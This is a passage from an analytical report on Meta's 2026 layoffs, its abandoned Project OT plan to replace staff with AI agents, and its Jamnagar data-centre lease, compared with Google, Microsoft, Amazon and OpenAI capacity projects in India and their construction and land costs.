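Lenders were less pleased than shareholders. On 22 October, the day after the results, a market measure of Meta's credit risk reached a record high. The Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 attributed this to Meta's AI spending plans in *AI支出计划引发担忧，Meta信用风险指标升至新高* (2026), though the $25bn penalty in New Mexico probably also contributed. Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about $825bn of commitments that compete with debt payments for cash, because they earn only interest even if the data centres make Meta much larger.

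Meta plans to raise more money by issuing a new class of non-voting shares, which would protect Zuckerberg's control of the company, The Straits Times reports. Meta will also move some investment from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual-reality division, to AI.

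## Meta's job cuts in 2026 and whether they pay for data centres

Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, in May 2026, a year in which it was roughly doubling its capital spending. In the memo announcing the layoffs, Meta linked them to its investments. The savings would easily cover a site the size of Jamnagar, but they are far too small to pay for Meta's data centres as a whole, despite claims in some news reports that they were doing so.

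### The cuts from January to June

Meta made smaller cuts in January and March. *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) dates about 700 layoffs in Reality Labs to April, but they were probably the March round. Meta's reported headcount fell only slightly in the first quarter, from 78,865 to 77,986.

In March, Reuters reported that Meta was planning to lay off 20% or more of its staff. Meta dismissed the report as "speculative". On 23 April Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees in a memo that about 8,000 of them would lose their jobs on 20 May. Meta would also leave 6,000 open roles unfilled.

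Gale wrote that the layoffs were meant to make Meta more efficient and to help "offset the other investments we're making". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) interprets those investments as Meta's heavy spending on AI. That is surely most of what Gale meant, but she didn't name data centres in the passage that Ruwitch quotes, and "other investments" could equally include the pay of newly hired AI researchers.

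Meta went ahead with the layoffs on 20 May and moved about 7,000 other employees into AI work the same week, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). Together, the layoffs and transfers affected almost one in five employees.

Meta announced the Jamnagar lease on 10 June, three weeks after the layoffs. On 13 June, IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had told staff he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. He admitted "mistakes" in the reorganisation and said managers were looking for new roles for employees reassigned to train AI models. His assurance did not cover cuts to individual divisions or layoffs after 2026.

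### Severance and headcount

Meta (2026) recorded $1.18bn of severance costs in the second quarter for the roughly 8,000 people it laid off, or about $147,500 each. Its headcount of 75,472 at the end of June still included them, but Meta expected most to drop out of the count by the end of September.

Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees at the end of June, 14% fewer than at the end of 2025. The May layoffs explain about 8,000 of the 11,400 jobs lost in that time. The other 3,400 must come from the earlier cuts and from departing employees whom Meta didn't replace. Gergely argues in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the layoffs and forced transfers set off a "resignation wave" among engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. The headcount figures fit that account, but a hiring slowdown could also explain them.

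### Project OT

The cuts had another motive besides saving money. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes a much larger plan called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. Zuckerberg and his senior managers devised it in January at a retreat in Hawaii. They wanted AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, while smaller teams of people oversaw the agents.

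Meta executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Some of the affected employees would move to new units and the rest would lose their jobs in two rounds, in May and November. A human-resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed Meta's cuts of about 25% three years earlier. Gergely suspects the real figure was 30% to 40% of the whole company.

Meta drew much of its inspiration from startups in Asia, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters investigation. Its managers had visited some of them in 2025 and admired how they organised their staff around AI. Meta planned to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people with the general job title of "builder". A single manager would oversee 30 to 50 of them, which would remove several layers of middle management. At least 11 units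 had adopted pods by June.

Zuckerberg had publicly hinted at this reasoning in January, when he said that one very talented person could now complete projects that used to need a big team (Fortune, 2026).

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that its most drastic scenarios involved cutting some teams by up to 60%. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priorities such as producing AI training data. It also said several major units were exempt, reassignment was always an alternative to layoffs, and it never meant to cut 60% of the whole company. "We didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," it told Reuters.

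The 7,000 transfers partly support Meta's version. Those employees cost $2.1bn to $3.5bn a year, assuming $300,000 to $500,000 each, and Meta could have saved some of that money by laying off many of them too. Instead, it moved them to work that it hoped would improve its AI, and some of them feared that they were training their own replacements.

### Why Meta dropped the second round

On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. Stan attributes this to AI agents that "did not deliver", but also notes that Reuters couldn't establish what changed his mind. Several reasons are plausible, and more than one may have mattered.

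The best explanation is probably the technology's weak results, since the plan depended on AI agents doing the work of the people who left. Politis reports that code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents also rose 40%, and staff spent 70% more time fixing them. Those figures don't show how much of the trouble came from AI-written code and how much from upheaval in the teams responsible for it.

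Gergely blames the upheaval for at least part of it. He reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs, and that some lost the people who knew their systems best. He also doubts that pods of three to five can look after large systems, because a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. In June, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts through a new AI customer-support tool. The failure was embarrassing, but it came too late to have influenced the decision in May.

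Staff discontent also grew. The share of favourable answers in Meta's internal survey fell from 74% to 55% over the period, according to Politis. Much of the anger concerned a program that recorded American employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program and that some compared Meta to a "data extraction factory". Zuckerberg defended the program by arguing that AI models learn from watching very capable people work, but Meta suspended it on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data had become visible to all staff.

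The technical obstacle may not last. Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents hadn't "accelerated" as quickly as he had expected, but he thought they would improve within three to six months. In October Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Gerut describes as its first frontier model. If Meta's agents are now good enough for the small pods to work, the case for another round of job cuts in 2027 will be stronger than it was in May. Reuters couldn't find out whether Meta plans further restructuring.

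### How much the layoffs save

The AFP article in The Straits Times states flatly that the cuts "are funding a massive race for infrastructure". A rough check of this claim is easy, although Meta hasn't published the savings it expects or what the people it laid off earned.

The estimate below assumes that each job costs $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits. It compares the savings with $140bn, the midpoint of Meta's capital spending forecast for 2026. The last row applies the human-resources executive's 25% figure to Meta's headcount at the end of March.

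| | Jobs | Saving per year | Share of 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs of 20 May | 8,000 | $2.4–4.0bn | 1.7–2.9% |
| Layoffs and unfilled roles | 14,000 | $4.2–7.0bn | 3.0–5.0% |
| A 25% cut | 19,500 | $5.9–9.8bn | 4.2–7.0% |

A full year's savings from the layoffs would pay for 6 to 11 days of capital expenditure at Meta's third-quarter rate. The 6,000 unfilled roles add to those savings only as an avoided future cost, because Meta was never paying those salaries.

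Meta's accounts allow a partial check on the assumed pay. In the first half of 2026 it recorded $13.7bn of share-based compensation (the value of shares given to staff), an annual rate of about $355,000 per employee on top of salaries. The average employee therefore probably costs more than $500,000 a year, but a few very large packages for AI researchers raise that average. A year earlier, before most of those researchers arrived, share pay ran at about $235,000 per employee. Even if each of the 8,000 employees laid off cost $600,000 a year, Meta would save only $4.8bn a year, or 3.4% of capex.

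The savings in 2026 itself are much smaller. If Meta had stopped paying everyone it laid off on 20 May, it would have saved $1.5bn to $2.5bn by the end of December. Severance of $1.18bn would reduce that to $0.3bn to $1.3bn, less than 1% of the year's capex. The actual saving is probably lower, since many people seem to have stayed on the payroll for weeks or months after the announcement.

Other changes in Meta's budget were also larger than the savings from the layoffs. In April, the month of Gale's memo, Meta raised the midpoint of its capex forecast by $10bn, at least two and a half times what the layoffs would save in a year. Share-based pay was $4.7bn higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, although headcount hardly changed. That increase is more than the highest estimate of what the layoffs would save in a full year.

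Much of the extra share pay probably went to AI specialists. Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers in 2025, and some offers reached $100m in total pay, according to HR Dive (2025). Forty packages of that size would cost $4bn, though Meta would spread the cost over several years and most offers were presumably smaller.

Meta's costs kept rising despite the layoffs. Meta reported total costs of $51.6bn in the third quarter, including a $9.9bn charge for the teenage mental-health settlement. Without that charge, costs were about $41.7bn, which was 36% higher than a year earlier and about 8% higher than in the second quarter, excluding that quarter's severance and legal charges. HR Dive reports that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, warned in October 2025 that costs would grow much faster in 2026, mainly because of infrastructure.

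It is more reasonable to say that the savings help Meta borrow, because they recur every year, whereas a building is a one-off purchase. At a hypothetical interest rate of 5%, $2.4bn to $4bn a year would cover the interest on $48bn to $80bn of debt. Meta had $83.7bn of long-term debt at the end of June, so the savings could cover most of the interest at that rate. Meta would still have to repay the principal and replace the servers after about five years.

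Gale's memo is therefore fair to use the word "offset" if it means offsetting a small part. "Funding" greatly overstates what the layoffs contribute. Even a 40% company-wide cut, the top of Gergely's guess, would have saved only $15.6bn a year at $500,000 per job, or 11% of capex.

### Wages and servers in the accounts

Layoffs help Meta's reported profit more than its ability to buy data centres. Salaries reduce both profit and cash in the year Meta pays them, whereas Meta pays for a server upfront and deducts the cost from profit gradually, through depreciation.

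Suppose Meta cuts $3bn a year from salaries and spends exactly that much on servers each year. The servers last five years, and Meta records a full year of depreciation in the year it buys them. Leaving out tax and electricity, the results would be:

| Year | Salaries saved | Depreciation | Effect on profit | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0bn | $0.6bn | +$2.4bn | None |
| 2 | $3.0bn | $1.2bn | +$1.8bn | None |
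| 3 | $3.0bn | $1.8bn | +$1.2bn | None |
| 4 | $3.0bn | $2.4bn | +$0.6bn | None |
| 5 | $3.0bn | $3.0bn | None | None |

In the first year, the swap raises Meta's reported profit by $2.4bn without giving it more cash. By the fifth year the gain has disappeared, because Meta is recording depreciation on five years' worth of servers.

Meta is near the beginning of this process on a much larger scale. In the first half of 2026 it spent $50.9bn on capex but recorded only $12.4bn of depreciation and amortisation, much of it on older equipment. Most of the cost of this year's servers will reduce profits in later years, when lower salaries will help offset it. Cutting salaries also helps Meta keep its promise of higher operating income in 2026, whereas cutting capex by the same amount would barely help in the first year.

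Pay in shares reduces profit like a salary, but Meta hands over shares instead of cash. If half of the laid-off employees' pay was in shares, the cash saving would be closer to $1.2bn to $2bn a year. Meta does spend some cash on share pay, mainly on the tax due when employees receive their shares, which came to $8.7bn in the first half of the year. Meta's measure of free cash flow excludes that tax, so lower share pay does little to improve the figure that investors were worrying about in July.

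### What investors made of the cuts

Investors seem to have cared less about the layoffs than about the spending they were meant to offset. In March, Fortune reported the view that Meta would put any savings into AI infrastructure rather than return them to shareholders. That has been right so far, at least in that Meta bought back no shares in the first half of the year.

Ortutay (2026) attributed the fall in Meta's second-quarter profit to legal expenses and severance from the layoffs. Operating income fell 8% from a year earlier, but would have risen about 9% without those charges. Meta's shares lost 4.2% in after-hours trading following the results (Associated Press, 2026), more likely because free cash flow had dropped 91% than because of severance, which was a one-off cost.

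Gergely questions whether Meta needed to save money this way, given its record revenue and profits. He suspects Zuckerberg was more afraid that a small, fast AI company would do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace, an early social network that lost its users within about three years. That would explain why Meta rushed to reorganise without financial pressure. This is speculation about Zuckerberg's thinking, but it fits the January plan better than cost-cutting alone does.

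Meta has since tried to repair its reputation with an advertisement about "betting on people" and a long essay by Zuckerberg on the future of AI. Staff who had read about Project OT may not have found them convincing.

### Whether the cuts are connected to Jamnagar

The layoffs and the Jamnagar lease happened within the same few months, affect the same company budget, and follow from Meta's decision to put AI first. Meta has not linked the two in any known document, and Gale's memo came out seven weeks before the lease became public.

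Meta appears to have planned the layoffs and the Jamnagar lease separately. It was reportedly talking to Reliance about AI partnerships in March 2025, ten months before the Hawaii retreat. A lease on a building designed for one tenant also usually takes months to negotiate, so Meta was probably working on it well before 20 May. The layoffs and the lease announcement most likely fell within three weeks of each other by coincidence.

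Meta didn't need the savings to pay for Jamnagar in 2026 either, because it will probably owe no rent until about June 2028. After that, savings of $2.4bn to $4bn a year would cover the rent 12 to 20 times over, at the $200m a year assumed earlier. They would also cover two or three times the estimated $1.2bn annual cost of the whole site, including servers and electricity. The savings would cover any single building of this size, but Meta has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on others.

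The job cuts and the data centre would be more directly connected if AI agents running at Jamnagar took over work that Meta's employees used to do. Meta would then be replacing salaries with rent, chips and electricity. Neither company has announced plans for this. Both have described the site as serving Meta's products, and most of its work will probably be for users.

There is also little information about how the cuts affected Meta's staff in India. IANS, an Indian news agency, gave only worldwide figures for the layoffs and transfers, and Meta publishes only a global headcount, so neither shows whether Indian offices lost more or less than a tenth of their staff. The data centre is unlikely to make up for any jobs Meta cut in India, because Reliance will run it and presumably employ most of the people who work there.

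## How Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI are getting capacity in India

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have all announced new computing capacity in India since October 2025. Their plans are hard to compare with Meta's lease because Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced sums of money, which cover different mixes of buildings, servers, staff and warehouses. OpenAI, like Meta, announced a capacity in megawatts. Google's project is the closest comparison because an Indian conglomerate is building much of it and has disclosed some of the terms that Meta and Reliance have kept private.

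### Google's plan for Visakhapatnam

Google (2025) announced on 14 October 2025 that it would invest about $15bn between 2026 and 2030 in an "AI hub" at Visakhapatnam, a port in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. The plan includes a "gigawatt-scale" data-centre campus, submarine cables, power lines, renewable generation and batteries. Google's partners are the Indian telecoms company Airtel and AdaniConneX, a joint venture between the Indian conglomerate Adani Group and the data-centre operator EdgeConneX.

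Google expects the campus to meet demand from both India and the rest of the world, as Meta's building is meant to. The new cables would also give India an international route besides those that land near Mumbai and Chennai.

Google's $15bn is less than a full gigawatt of AI computing would normally cost. By Epoch AI's figures, the servers and networking alone would cost $26bn. Google designs its own AI chips, which should cost it less than Nvidia's, and Adani is paying for some of the buildings. Even so, Google may not expect to fill the campus by 2030.

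Construction began in April 2026 at Tarluvada, one of three sites around the city. Reuters reporters saw earthmovers working below a cleared hillside there on 3 August, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google’s $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). Google expects the data centre to be running in 2028, the same year Reliance has promised to deliver Meta's. Adani told investors in July 2026 that the first 400MW would be ready within two and a half years, which means by October 2028 if it was counting from the start of construction, or by January 2029 if from July.

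### Who will own Google's buildings

Adani will probably own a large part of the campus, although Google calls the whole $15bn its own investment. Andhra Pradesh transferred the land to an Adani company at the request of Raiden Infotech, a Google subsidiary. Adani is also borrowing the money for the first 400MW.

Adani's chief financial officer, Jugeshinder Singh, said on the July call that construction would cost 700m to 750m rupees per megawatt, according to Outlook Business' *30000 crore for 400 MW* (2026). At that rate, 400MW would cost up to 300bn rupees (about $3.2bn). Adani plans to borrow 70% to 80% of that for around seven years, backed by contracts that give it about ten years of predictable revenue. The customer will supply the GPUs.

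Google's position in this first phase is therefore close to a tenant's. At Adani's construction cost per megawatt, the 168MW Jamnagar data centre would cost roughly $1.2bn to $1.3bn, compared with the $2.0bn estimated from Epoch AI's mostly American data. If Singh's target return of about 12% a year applies to the full construction cost, a building of Meta's size would have to earn $150m to $160m a year after operating costs. So the $200m rent assumed earlier is in the right range but may be a little high.

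The Adani contract's ten years of revenue may be more informative. They suggest that an Indian landlord can finance a large building with a contract about half as long as the 18 to 20 years Meta accepted on other leases in July 2026. A term of about ten years at Jamnagar would end in the late 2030s.

Adani has little experience of building at this scale. Adani Enterprises (2026) reported that AdaniConneX had just over 55MW in operation in April 2026, so the 400MW order was about seven times that. By the end of June, its contracts totalled more than 960MW (Adani Enterprises, 2026). Reliance also plans to build far more than it has built before, but the 168MW it has promised Meta is less than half the size of Adani's first order from Google.

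Google may also share the campus with other companies. In Adani Enterprises' *Q2 & H1 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Singh called Google "one of the campus participants" and said confidentiality prevented him from discussing the development plan. It is still unclear how the partners will divide the rest of the gigawatt, including how much Airtel's data-centre company, Nxtra, will build.

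### Land and subsidies

Andhra Pradesh offered Google incentives worth up to 220bn rupees (about $2.3bn), including a 25% discount on three plots totalling 480 acres, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025). The incentives equal up to a quarter of the 875bn rupees that Google's Raiden Infotech planned to invest. That investment is less than $10bn, so Google's $15bn must include something more, perhaps the cables or some of the energy projects.

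Some of the subsidy may go to Google's partners. Raiden asked the state to let them claim the incentives alongside it, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* (2025). The Free Press Journal's *Andhra Pradesh government allots 480 acres of land in Visakhapatnam, Anakapalli districts* reports that Raiden's list included Adani Infra (which received the land), Airtel and four other Adani and Airtel companies.

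The land has also caused disputes. A farmer told the news agency AFP that she felt like crying when she saw what had happened to her mango and cashew trees, although she had received more than $82,000 for two acres. The state says it is also building new homes for people who lived on the site. AFP's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026) puts the site at 600 acres, a quarter more than the state originally allotted, but does not explain the difference.

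Opponents have also petitioned the Andhra Pradesh High Court to cancel the project's environmental clearance and the allotment of 160 acres that belonged to a temple endowment, according to The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026).

### Water and wildlife at Visakhapatnam

According to government figures, Visakhapatnam needs 480 million litres of water a day but receives 410 million. The city often rations water. Protesters have marched with banners reading "We cannot drink DATA".

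Google says it will use air cooling. Alexander Smith, its head of infrastructure and energy for Asia-Pacific, told AFP that Google's own assessment had found pressure on the local watershed, which influenced the choice. At the rate estimated for Jamnagar, evaporative cooling at a one-gigawatt site would use about 45 million litres of water a day, almost two-thirds of the city's existing shortfall. But air cooling normally uses more electricity, and Google doesn't disclose how much power each of its sites uses.

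Air cooling also wouldn't prevent any damage that construction might do to the water supply. On 10 June 2026, the day Meta and Reliance announced their lease, an Adani company received environmental clearance for a 512MW data centre just uphill from the Mudasarlova reservoir, which supplies drinking water to the city. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, has appealed to the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. He argues that excavation could block seven streams that feed the reservoir and that nobody independently studied the catchment.

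Rao's appeal also concerns wildlife, because the site is 750 metres from the Kambalakonda sanctuary, home to leopards and pangolins. According to *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* (Thyagarajan, 2026), Rao argues that a project so close to a protected area needed a stricter review by the central government, but a state authority cleared it as an ordinary construction project. The tribunal asked the central government to respond and set another hearing for 26 October, but there is no clear report of the result.

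The clearance puts the cost of the 512MW data centre at 177bn rupees. Per megawatt, this is about half of Singh's figure, so the two estimates probably cover different things.

In a separate High Court case, the campaign group Jal Biradari argues that the project will strain a nearby reservoir. Andhra Pradesh told the court in August that it was taking every step to protect the environment (Pratap, 2026, *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*). None of the cases appears to have stopped construction, and AFP found excavators still clearing forest and farmland in October.

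Google has tried to win local support with a watershed plan, drinking-water plants and training for more than 1,000 people in the fishing community, according to the company. The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026) reports that Smith also said Google "fully funds" any power upgrades its sites require and plans to invest in new clean energy in Visakhapatnam. Funding the upgrades protects local customers from the bill, as does Meta's promise to pay for energy and water at Jamnagar. Campaigners are asking for a halt to new data centres across the state until independent studies of their effects are published.

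### Microsoft's $17.5bn

Microsoft said on 9 December 2025 that it would spend $17.5bn in India from 2026 to 2029, on top of the $3bn it promised in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It expected to finish spending the $3bn by the end of 2026, so that part is the most likely to have been spent already.

Microsoft's $17.5bn covers more than data centres. HCAMag's *Microsoft announces $17.5 billion investment in India* (2025) lists cloud and AI infrastructure, training programmes and the growth of Microsoft's operations in the country, but doesn't break down the total. Staff could account for a substantial part of it. If Microsoft counted the pay of all its employees in India, who number over 22,000, at a hypothetical average of $50,000 a year, that would come to $4.4bn over four years. Microsoft also plans to give 20 million people AI skills by 2030, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft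 commits $17.5bn towards India’s AI and cloud transformation*.

Das (2025) notes in *Microsoft steps up India AI game with $17.5 billion* that Microsoft did not say how much capacity it would build. Even if the whole $17.5 billion went on AI data centres and servers, it would pay for only about 460MW at Epoch AI's rates.

Microsoft's largest project is a new cloud region in Hyderabad, in the southern state of Telangana. A cloud region is a cluster of data centres from which a company sells computing to nearby customers. This one has three "availability zones", groups of buildings separate enough that a failure in one should leave the others working. Microsoft planned to open the region in mid-2026, according to DW, but it is unclear whether it did. The company is also expanding its existing sites in Chennai, Hyderabad and Pune.

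Microsoft presents these regions as its own, though a cloud company can run a region partly from leased buildings. Microsoft has not made clear who will supply the regions' power. The intended customers are mainly Indian, including government bodies. Kumaresan (2025) reports in *Satya Nadella Announces Microsoft's $17.5 B Commitment To Build India's AI Infrastructure* that Microsoft will offer "sovereign" versions of its cloud to customers with stricter legal and privacy requirements.

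### Amazon's $35bn

Amazon has made the largest pledge of the four and the least specific to data centres. On 10 December 2025 it promised to invest more than $35bn in India by 2030 across all its businesses, including online shopping, deliveries and cloud computing. It had already invested nearly $40bn in the country, according to W.Media's *Amazon plans to invest US$ 35 billion in India by 2030* (2025).

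The best available figure for Amazon's data centres is $12.7bn. In the same month, Amazon (2025) said it was "on track" to invest that amount in cloud and AI infrastructure in Telangana and Maharashtra by 2030. Amazon first made this promise in May 2023, so it must already have spent part of the money by the time it announced the $35bn. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest $35B in India by 2030* (2025) found it unclear how much of the $35bn would go to the cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

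Amazon added about $13bn for cloud and AI in June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). If this is separate from the 2023 promise, AWS now plans to spend nearly $26bn between 2023 and 2030.

University of Georgia's *Amazon pledges additional $13 bn in India AI investment* reports that, after the June announcement, Amazon put its total investment in India from 2010 to 2030 at over $88bn. This includes the nearly $40bn already invested, the $35bn pledge and the extra $13bn. Amazon had therefore spent almost half of the total before December 2025, presumably much of it on warehouses and deliveries.

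Confirmed spending on data centres is far smaller. AWS has invested more than $3.7bn in cloud infrastructure in Maharashtra since 2016, according to Verdict. That figure may be out of date. Amazon's *AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* (2023) gave a total of $16.4bn by 2030, including $12.7bn of new investment, which leaves the same $3.7bn for earlier years.

AWS opened its first Indian cloud region about a decade ago and a second in 2022. It sells computing from both to customers such as Axis Bank and the tyre maker Apollo. Amazon hasn't given a capacity for its planned expansion, and it is not clear how many of the buildings it will own. It has power contracts with at least three Indian wind farms, with a combined capacity of 379MW, according to Amazon's *AWS fact sheet India*. One belongs to CleanMax, Meta's main renewable supplier in India, and only one is in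 a state where AWS is expanding.

Amazon has also met opposition in Thane, near Mumbai, where residents have protested against a large data centre over its use of land, electricity and water, according to Hindustan Times' *India* (2026).

### OpenAI and Tata

OpenAI's agreement with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, is the closest in size to Meta's. The companies announced it at India's AI summit in February 2026. It begins with 100MW and could grow to one gigawatt. OpenAI is the first customer of HyperVault, TCS's new data-centre business, according to Developing Telecoms' *OpenAI partners with Tata to boost India's AI infrastructure* (2026). The companies describe the project as part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500bn programme to build data centres around the world.

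TCS will develop the data centres and promises liquid cooling and "green energy". Bizz Buzz's *Tata, OpenAI to build AI infra* reports that TCS expects them to serve Indian and global businesses. OpenAI wants to run its most advanced models inside India, an idea it had reportedly discussed with Reliance a year earlier.

The arrangement looks like either a lease or a contract for computing, depending on who will buy the chips, which the companies haven't made clear. There is also no sign of a named site, an opening date or any construction by December 2026. For now the project is less advanced than Google's and probably Meta's.

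### The claim that $400bn flowed into Indian AI

In its article on the Meta lease, TNW wrote that more than $400bn "flowed into" India's AI ecosystem over the past year, mostly for data centres and the power to run them, but it gave no source for the figure.

The figure can't be money that companies had actually spent. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) puts India's installed capacity at about 1.9GW in the year to March 2026 and expects another 4.5GW over the next five years. Building all 6.4GW and filling it with AI servers would cost about $243bn at Epoch AI's rates. To reach the figure, companies would have had to spend far more than that in 12 months, when most of the capacity did not exist and many of the existing buildings held cheaper, ordinary servers.

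Pledges are a much better explanation. The largest ones announced in the year before TNW's article add up to slightly more than $400bn:

| Announcement | Sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adani, February 2026 | $100bn | To 2035 | Data centres and renewable power |
| Investment by others that Adani expects to follow | $150bn | To 2035 | Manufacturing, servers and cloud services |
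| Reliance, February 2026 | About $110bn | Seven years | Data centres and AI services |
| Amazon, December 2025 | $35bn | To 2030 | All of Amazon's businesses |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | $17.5bn | 2026–2029 | Data centres, training and operations |
| Google, October 2025 | About $15bn | 2026–2030 | Data centres, cables and energy |
| Total | About $428bn | | |

The $400bn may come from a different list, but any such list would have the same problems. More than a third of this total is investment that Adani hopes other companies will make, according to Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). Some of the rest may count the same buildings twice, because Adani's plan builds on its partnership with Google. The spending is also spread over up to nine years, whereas TNW's wording suggests it had already happened.

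Google, Microsoft and Amazon account for $67.5bn of the pledges in the table. If Amazon's cloud spending was still $12.7bn, no more than about $45bn of that was for cloud and AI.

In the week of the Meta announcement, AirTrunk, a company backed by the American investor Blackstone, said it would spend $30bn on 5GW of data-centre capacity in India by 2030, according to iAfrica. That would be more than twice India's present capacity.

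### Meta's lease beside the other four

| | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Jamnagar | Visakhapatnam | Hyderabad, Chennai and Pune | Maharashtra and Telangana | Unknown |
| Capacity | 168MW, can expand | About 1GW, with 400MW ordered from Adani | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 100MW, could reach 1GW |
| Sum announced | None | About $15bn | $17.5bn, including training and operations | $35bn for all businesses, then $13bn for cloud and AI | Unknown |
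| Due | June 2028 | First part in 2028 | New region in mid-2026, rest by 2029 | By 2030 | Unknown |
| Owner of the building | Reliance | Probably Adani for the first 400MW | Probably Microsoft in part | Unclear | Probably TCS |
| Power | Reliance's renewable plants | New renewable projects with partners | Unclear | Includes wind contracts | "Green energy" through TCS |
| Main users | Meta's own products, in India and abroad | Google's products and cloud customers, in India and abroad | Indian businesses and government | Indian cloud customers | Businesses in India and abroad |
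| Position in late 2026 | Apparently under way | Earthworks | Opening of new region unconfirmed | Two regions running | No construction reported |

Meta's choice to let an Indian conglomerate build and finance the data centre is fairly ordinary. Google and OpenAI are doing much the same, and Google will also bring its own chips. Microsoft and Amazon have less need for a partner like Reliance because they have run data centres in India for years.

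Jamnagar is also a fairly ordinary location for a new Indian data centre. KPMG estimates that Bengaluru, Chennai, Mumbai and the Delhi area hold about 90% of India's data-centre capacity, but finds that new projects are increasingly moving to smaller cities with more land, better access to power and state incentives. Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar both fit that description.

Meta's reliance on one group for almost everything is more unusual. Google has split the work at Visakhapatnam between Adani and Airtel, so it can turn to one if the other falls behind. Meta would find it much harder to replace Reliance.

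In return, Meta avoids some of Google's problems. Reliance already had a large industrial complex at Jamnagar, so it didn't need the state to hand over farmland or temple land for this project, and using desalinated seawater avoids drawing on a city's reservoir. But at Bhogapuram, north of Visakhapatnam, two farmers won local elections in November 2026 after campaigning against a data centre that Reliance plans to build there, according to *From US midterms to AP local body polls* (Meenakshi and Singaravel, 2026).

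Meta is also the only one of the five that hasn't said it will sell computing or AI services to other businesses from its new Indian capacity.

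## Whether India offers cheaper power, land and construction

Construction costs much less in India than in the United States, but electricity from Gujarat's public grid costs more than electricity in Texas, and land is a minor expense compared with servers. Low cost is still a common explanation for these projects. TNW lists "cheaper land, available power, and a billion-plus users", and adds that AI is straining the American and European grids.

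The comparison below is based on an IT load of 168MW, a PUE of 1.2 and the site running at full power all year. If 168MW is instead the site's total power, the figures for the building, electricity and servers fall by a sixth. Rupee prices are converted at 94.8 to the dollar, the rate Reliance Industries used for its annual results.

### Construction

The British consultancy Turner & Townsend compares building costs in 52 markets. Its *Data centre construction cost trends* puts the 2025 cost at $9.8 per watt of IT load in Phoenix and Columbus, $9.9 in Atlanta and $13.3 in Silicon Valley. Mumbai's cost is $6.64, the second-lowest in the index, according to Storyboard18's *Mumbai ranks second-cheapest city worldwide for data centre construction* (2025). At those rates, a 168MW building would cost $1.12bn in Mumbai, about a third less than the $1.65bn it would cost in Phoenix.

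Turner & Townsend bases the index on an air-cooled data centre of 30 to 50MW designed for a single hyperscaler. The index includes import duties on the building's equipment but excludes land, utility works, professional fees and the computers. The Jamnagar data centre will be several times larger and will probably need liquid cooling for its AI racks. Liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% to the cost in the United States and could add more in India. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reports that 83% of the industry experts surveyed thought suppliers were poorly prepared to deliver advanced cooling.

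Adani quoted a cost of about $7.4m to $7.9m per megawatt for Google's first phase at Visakhapatnam. That is 11% to 19% above the Mumbai figure but well below the Phoenix one, which supports the view that construction is cheaper in India.

Building in Jamnagar could cost more than building in Mumbai, because a new market often lacks experienced builders and suppliers. Lagos entered the index in 2024 as the seventh most expensive market and fell to 27th a year later as its supply chain developed. Reliance may avoid much of that early cost because it already employs large contractors at its refinery.

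India's cost advantage comes mainly from local labour and contractors, since equipment prices are similar everywhere. In KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026), construction costs 26% more in Britain than in Spain, while equipment costs vary by only 8% across Europe. India's cost advantage over the United States may grow. *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* (Iacobacci, 2026) finds that the boom is putting pressure on American construction, where much of the work is in Northern Virginia and Texas.

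### Land

Land is the weakest part of the argument that India is cheaper. Andhra Pradesh originally allotted 480 acres for Google's campus of about one gigawatt, so a 168MW site would need about 81 acres at the same density. One farmer there received roughly $41,000 an acre, and at that price the land would cost about $3.3m.

At a hypothetical $2m an acre, a price more typical of a crowded American data-centre district than of rural Louisiana, 81 acres would cost about $160m, so the saving on land would be less than 4% of the cost of the servers. Reliance may also have had room in its existing complex for Meta's building.

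KPMG names land as a reason Indian projects are moving to smaller cities, but it refers to availability, not price. Large plots with power nearby are hard to find in Mumbai.

### Electricity prices

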